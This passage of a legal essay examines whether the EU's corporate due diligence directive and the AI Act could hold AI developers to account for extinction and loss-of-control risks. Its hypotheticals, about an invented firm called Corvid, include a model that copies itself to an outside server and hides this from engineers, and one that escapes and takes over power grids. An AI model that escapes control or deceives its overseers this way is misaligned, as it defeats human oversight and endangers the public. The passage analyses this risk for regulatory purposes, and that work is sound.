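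This definition is narrower than the one in the UN office's guide because it requires an abuse. Birchall's investor, whose purchases push up rents, has an adverse impact in the UN sense but has probably not abused anyone's right to housing. The abuse requirement also means that extinction does not automatically fall under the directive.

The original text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes recitals, which are non-binding explanations that guide judges in interpreting the articles. Recital 32 says "abuse" should be interpreted in line with international human rights law. Recital 37 refers companies to the UN office's guide for examples, so the broader idea of an impact may still influence how companies and regulators apply the narrower one.

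### Extinction as an abuse of the right to life

The right to life is the first item in the Annex, so a claim about extinction does not have to meet the three conditions. The "persons" would be the 8.2 billion people now alive. People not yet born probably do not count, but the living should be enough for that part of the definition. The directive also does not require anyone to be more exposed than others, a requirement that was the obstacle for individuals at the European Court of Human Rights.

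The difficult word for a claimant is "abuse." The Annex gives one example for the right to life, in which security guards kill someone while protecting a company's property because the company failed to instruct or control them. This helps a claimant because the company is at fault for not controlling the guards, even though they act on their own initiative and it may never have wanted anyone to die. A developer that loses control of AI agents on its own servers would be at fault in much the same way. Under the Annex, abuse is also "not restricted to" such cases.

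A lawful training run could be an abuse if the risk it imposed on other people was unreasonable. A developer would object that abuse means wrongdoing, and that training a model is lawful. The Annex ties the right to life to Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids only arbitrary killing. But in its 2019 comment on that article, the Human Rights Committee does not equate "arbitrary" with "illegal". It also considers whether conduct was reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

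Suppose Corvid, an invented American developer, discovers in tests that a model copied itself to an outside server and hid this from the engineers. If Corvid gives a more capable version internet access without finding out why the model did this, a regulator that accepted such a system might kill people could fairly call the decision a potential abuse of the right to life. If Corvid finds the cause, corrects it and lets independent engineers check the result, the regulator would probably be satisfied, even though some risk of catastrophe would remain.

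That would fit the directive, which requires companies to take "appropriate measures" but not to guarantee that harm never happens. These are measures that are reasonably available to the company and match the severity and likelihood of the harm. The German collider order is stricter, since it requires the state to make sure that science can practically exclude an apocalyptic outcome. A company could meet its duty under the CSDDD while the state supervising it was breaching its own duty.

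### A very severe and unlikely harm

The directive measures severity much as the UN office does, so no impact ranks above extinction. But a company has to identify a risk before it must do anything about it. Under the 2026 amendment, companies now start with a scoping exercise to find the general areas where adverse impacts are "most likely to occur and to be most severe", then examine only those areas in depth.

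Corvid buys chips that contain cobalt. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that ten miners in its supply chain will die next year, and a one in 10,000 chance that its own model will kill everyone. The expected deaths are five in the mines and 820,000 from the model. If Corvid multiplies severity by likelihood, the model ranks first. If it reads the word "and" as requiring an area to rank high on both, the model is excluded at the first stage, because a one in 10,000 chance is not likely by any ordinary standard.

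The articles give no formula for combining the two factors. The UN office gives severity more weight, which would put the model first. A regulator that followed the recital referring to the office's guide could insist on that order. The European Union's 2026 recitals give slight support to the opposite approach. According to recital 40, companies need not identify every adverse impact and face no penalty for missing one if they took appropriate measures. Under Article 9, a company also faces no penalty merely for leaving a "less significant" impact until later.

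A developer that had overlooked an obscure danger could rely on these rules, but a company whose chief executive has publicly warned about human extinction would find that much harder. The scoping exercise uses only reasonably available information. That limit mainly protects suppliers from excessive questionnaires, and Corvid already has its own test results.

Once Corvid has identified the risk, Article 10 requires it to prevent the harm or, if that is not possible, to reduce the risk adequately. It may have to draw up a prevention plan with deadlines and indicators, invest in safer facilities, or change its business plan and the design of its products. It may also have to work with other companies within the limits of competition law, which could restrict agreements between developers to slow down. The article does not expressly require a company to abandon a project, but national regulators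 can order a company to stop conduct that breaks the rules and can impose interim measures when there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". The word "imminent" could be as much of an obstacle here as it was in Lliuya's suit against RWE.

### Loss of control and the three conditions

The right to life would cover deaths caused by a developer losing control of its systems. If nobody died, the other listed rights would cover little of the harm. The baker whose account a payment system froze might invoke the right to privacy. The Annex also refers to Article 1 of the Covenant, on the self-determination of peoples, but only in connection with land, natural resources and means of subsistence. It leaves out the political part, a people's freedom to decide how it is governed.

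The best candidate is therefore the unlisted right to take part in public affairs and to vote, under Article 25 of the Covenant.

**Can a company abuse it?** This condition is probably met, because the CSDDD requires only that companies be able to abuse the right. Article 25 is mainly about what states must do, since states hold elections, but a mine owner who locked his workers in on polling day would plainly be interfering with their right to vote. In its 1996 comment on the article, the Human Rights Committee asked states to make "abusive interference" with voting a crime, which presupposes that private people can commit it.

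Most claims would fail on the requirement that the abuse directly impair a protected interest. The mine owner directly keeps the worker from voting. A loss of control would affect voters through several steps: a company trains a model, the model escapes and takes over power grids and payment networks, and parliament can no longer correct them. Only then does a citizen's vote lose its effect, even though officials still count it. The claimant would also have to show that the Covenant protects her interest in having a government with real power as well as her interest in voting for one. The Committee's broad reading of "public affairs" helps her show this, but it doesn't make the impairment more direct.

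A gradual loss of control is even harder to count as an adverse impact, because it results from thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries deciding to rely on AI, and no single company directly impairs anything. A claim would be strongest against a company that built a system to run a state's tax collection and knew that officials could not correct it, because the company's work would be only one or two causal steps from the conduct of public affairs.

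**Could the company have foreseen the risk?** The wording favours claimants, because the company need only have been able to foresee a risk that the right "may be affected". Regulators must consider the sector and the nature of the company's business, and developers of advanced AI often discuss loss of control. The risk that engineers might lose control of a model is distinct from the risk that citizens might lose their say in government, but the second follows fairly obviously if the loss of control is large and permanent.

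The European Commission could clarify which unlisted rights matter in the guidelines it must publish by July 2027. Its *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026) gave specific rights of the child as an example of unlisted rights that the directive covers, and asked whether the guidelines should contain examples of impacts. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU replied in July that any examples should be expressly non-binding and should not expand the directive. An example about political participation would probably face that objection, and one about AI certainly would.

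### What the climate judgments could add

Neither climate judgment rests on a treaty that the Annex names, but both could influence how judges read the rights it lists. The EU's Court of Justice interprets directives in light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's right to private life has the same meaning as Article 8 of the European Convention, on which the Swiss judgment is based. The Human Rights Committee's decision on the Torres Strait Islands is more closely connected to the Annex, because it rests partly on Article 17 of the Covenant, which the Annex refers to.

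*Neubauer* mainly established that a future burden can be treated as a present infringement. The directive already covers potential impacts, so the climate rulings would add less than one might expect. A claimant would need their reasoning more for causation. Article 10 requires a company to consider whether it would cause the harm alone or together with a subsidiary or business partner, but it has no rule for competitors. If Corvid argued that a rival would build the same system anyway, a regulator could apply the Strasbourg court's "real prospect" test.

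*Neubauer* could also help interpret the directive's requirement that a prevention plan have "reasonable and clearly defined timelines", because the German judges explained why a plan must come early enough for people to adjust. A developer's plan to work out shutdown methods only after its systems were running hospitals would be open to the same criticism as the German Act.

The argument against using the judgments is that lawmakers treated climate separately in this directive. They left the Paris Agreement out of the Annex, which lists environmental treaties on matters from mercury to pollution by ships. Instead, according to a summary by the sustainability organisation Preferred by Nature (2025), Article 22 of the 2024 version required companies to adopt and carry out a plan to make their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. This suggests that lawmakers did not see warming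 as an ordinary adverse impact.

The EU legislature then deleted the article on climate plans. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2025) records that several governments wanted to keep the duty and several others wanted to remove it, and proposed that companies should only have to adopt a plan. According to the law firm Noerr's summary, *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*, the Commission and the Council both initially favoured simpler requirements, but the final version dropped the plan altogether. The recitals call the provisions disproportionate, citing the administrative burden and possible legal uncertainty. A company could argue that judges should not read climate case law into the directive after the legislature removed its climate article.

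A claimant could reply that lawmakers objected to a particular plan and its paperwork, and said nothing about the meaning of the right to life. That seems sound. A claimant could also argue that, with the special article gone, emissions might fall under the general duty, because the Annex still prohibits "harmful emissions" that damage a person's health. That seems optimistic, given why lawmakers removed the article. But a claimant in an AI case does not need to win this dispute. They can rely on the Covenant and the Human Rights Committee's comments on it, to which the Annex leads directly, and use the climate judgments only for causation and timing.

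### Which AI developers would be covered

The directive covers companies formed in the EU that have more than 5,000 employees and worldwide sales of more than €1.5 billion a year, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million before the amendment. A company from outside the EU is covered if it has sales of more than €1.5 billion within the EU. Its number of employees does not matter, because lawmakers thought the EU's concept of an employee would be difficult to apply abroad. Sales are counted across the whole group, and a company must exceed the threshold in two consecutive years.

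Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta easily meet the sales threshold through their other business. Alphabet's duties would extend to its British subsidiary, Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic probably meet the threshold too, depending on how much of their revenue comes from the EU. A company with worldwide sales of €15 billion would need to make a tenth of those sales in the EU. For companies from outside the EU, the test uses sales from the year before last, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 will probably decide who is covered when the rules start to apply in July 2029.

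The thresholds measure commercial size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The French developer Mistral had several hundred employees in 2025, so it would be exempt even if it sold as much in Europe as an American competitor that was covered. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Europeans can run them without paying it anything. A developer that gave its model away might have no sales in the EU and so be exempt, however dangerous the model was. The Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to lower the thresholds, including for companies in high-risk sectors.

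### Training runs and customers' use

A company's duties cover its own operations, which for a developer include training a model, testing it and using it internally. Those duties would clearly cover an AI agent's escape during Corvid's own tests.

The directive mostly excludes harm that customers cause. A company must examine its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and its "chain of activities". This chain includes the suppliers who help it make a product or provide a service, but on the customer side it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. The directive's 2024 recitals exclude the customer side of services altogether. During the negotiations, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre unsuccessfully urged lawmakers to cover other people's use of technology products.

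So if a user designed a pathogen with Corvid's model, the user's conduct would be outside Corvid's duties. A claimant could reply that when the model runs on Corvid's servers, producing the answer is one of Corvid's own operations, but this would make every online service responsible for whatever its customers did, and the limit on the chain of activities would have little effect. A more convincing, narrower argument is that deciding which requests to refuse and which accounts to block is Corvid's own work, so failing to do this with reasonable care could be a failure of its own diligence. If Corvid published the model's weights instead of hosting it, only the decision to publish would be its own operation.

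For a gradual loss of control, the companies that buy AI may matter more than those that sell it. If a European electricity company above the size threshold lets an AI system balance its grid, the AI developer becomes one of its suppliers. The electricity company would have to examine the risk, could request information from the developer where necessary, and would have to seek a contractual promise that its staff can switch the system off. If these steps failed, it would have to suspend the relationship as a last resort, where the contract or the law allowed this.

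But the company need not suspend if it can reasonably expect that doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm, such as the collapse of a power grid that depends on the AI system. The duty to suspend would therefore lapse when dependence on the system was greatest, so a regulator would have to act while a manual alternative still worked.

### The AI Act already names loss of control

The EU regulates the most capable AI models directly through its AI Act of 2024. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of models that pose such a risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk, report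 serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The code of practice of July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Extinction is not listed separately, although weapons and loss of control are the routes to it that experts discuss most.

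| | AI Act and code of practice | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, whatever their sales | Very large companies, whatever they make |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | July 2029 |
| Loss of control | The code names it | Covered only as an abuse of a human right |
| Work before a model reaches the market | The Act exempts much research and testing, but signatories of the code agree to assess risks during development | Covered as the company's own operations |
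| Formal complaints to the regulator | Mainly from companies that build on the model | From anyone with reasons based on objective circumstances |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover |

The code is strong evidence that the danger is foreseeable. A company that has promised a regulator it will assess the risk of losing control cannot easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Meta never made that promise, but the test is what a company could have foreseen given its sector, and the whole sector knows the code. The code therefore largely satisfies the third condition for an unlisted right, but it does not help with the second, because a foreseeable harm may still be indirect.

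The other view is that lawmakers have already decided how to deal with these risks, because they wrote detailed rules for AI models and left AI out of the CSDDD. According to the EU's 2026 recitals, the CSDDD does not aim to be a comprehensive framework for protecting human rights, and specific rules, such as those on product safety, are separate from it. In the BMW case, German judges declined to set an earlier end date for petrol cars than the EU had chosen, and a court might be equally reluctant to add to the AI Act.

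The text supports this view only in part. Under Article 1(3) of the directive, a more specific EU law that pursues the same objectives prevails only to the extent that the two conflict. A developer can obey both laws by doing whatever the stricter one requires, so they would rarely conflict. The same 2026 recital says that due diligence complements specific legal duties rather than replaces them. Unlike the rules that applied to BMW, the AI Act also leaves room for further duties, because its duty to reduce systemic risk has no fixed end point. The better reading seems to be that the AI Act is the main route, but that the CSDDD still applies to large developers where the Act has gaps, especially for work on models that never reach the market.

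The amendment leaves room for a third route through national law. Member states may not write general due diligence duties that differ from the core of the directive, but recital 38 lets them regulate specific products, services or situations, and mentions "emerging specific risks". A national law on AI training runs above a certain size might qualify, but one covering the whole AI sector would not. Such a law would also have to be compatible with the AI Act, which limits what states can add.

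The two EU laws could work together. Under the CSDDD, Off Switch, the invented association, could send a concern to a regulator without meeting the Strasbourg rules on standing. If the regulator investigated, it could require Corvid to hand over the risk assessments the company had written under the code of practice. The regulator would then have to decide whether the risk was reasonable, with Corvid's own account of it as evidence.
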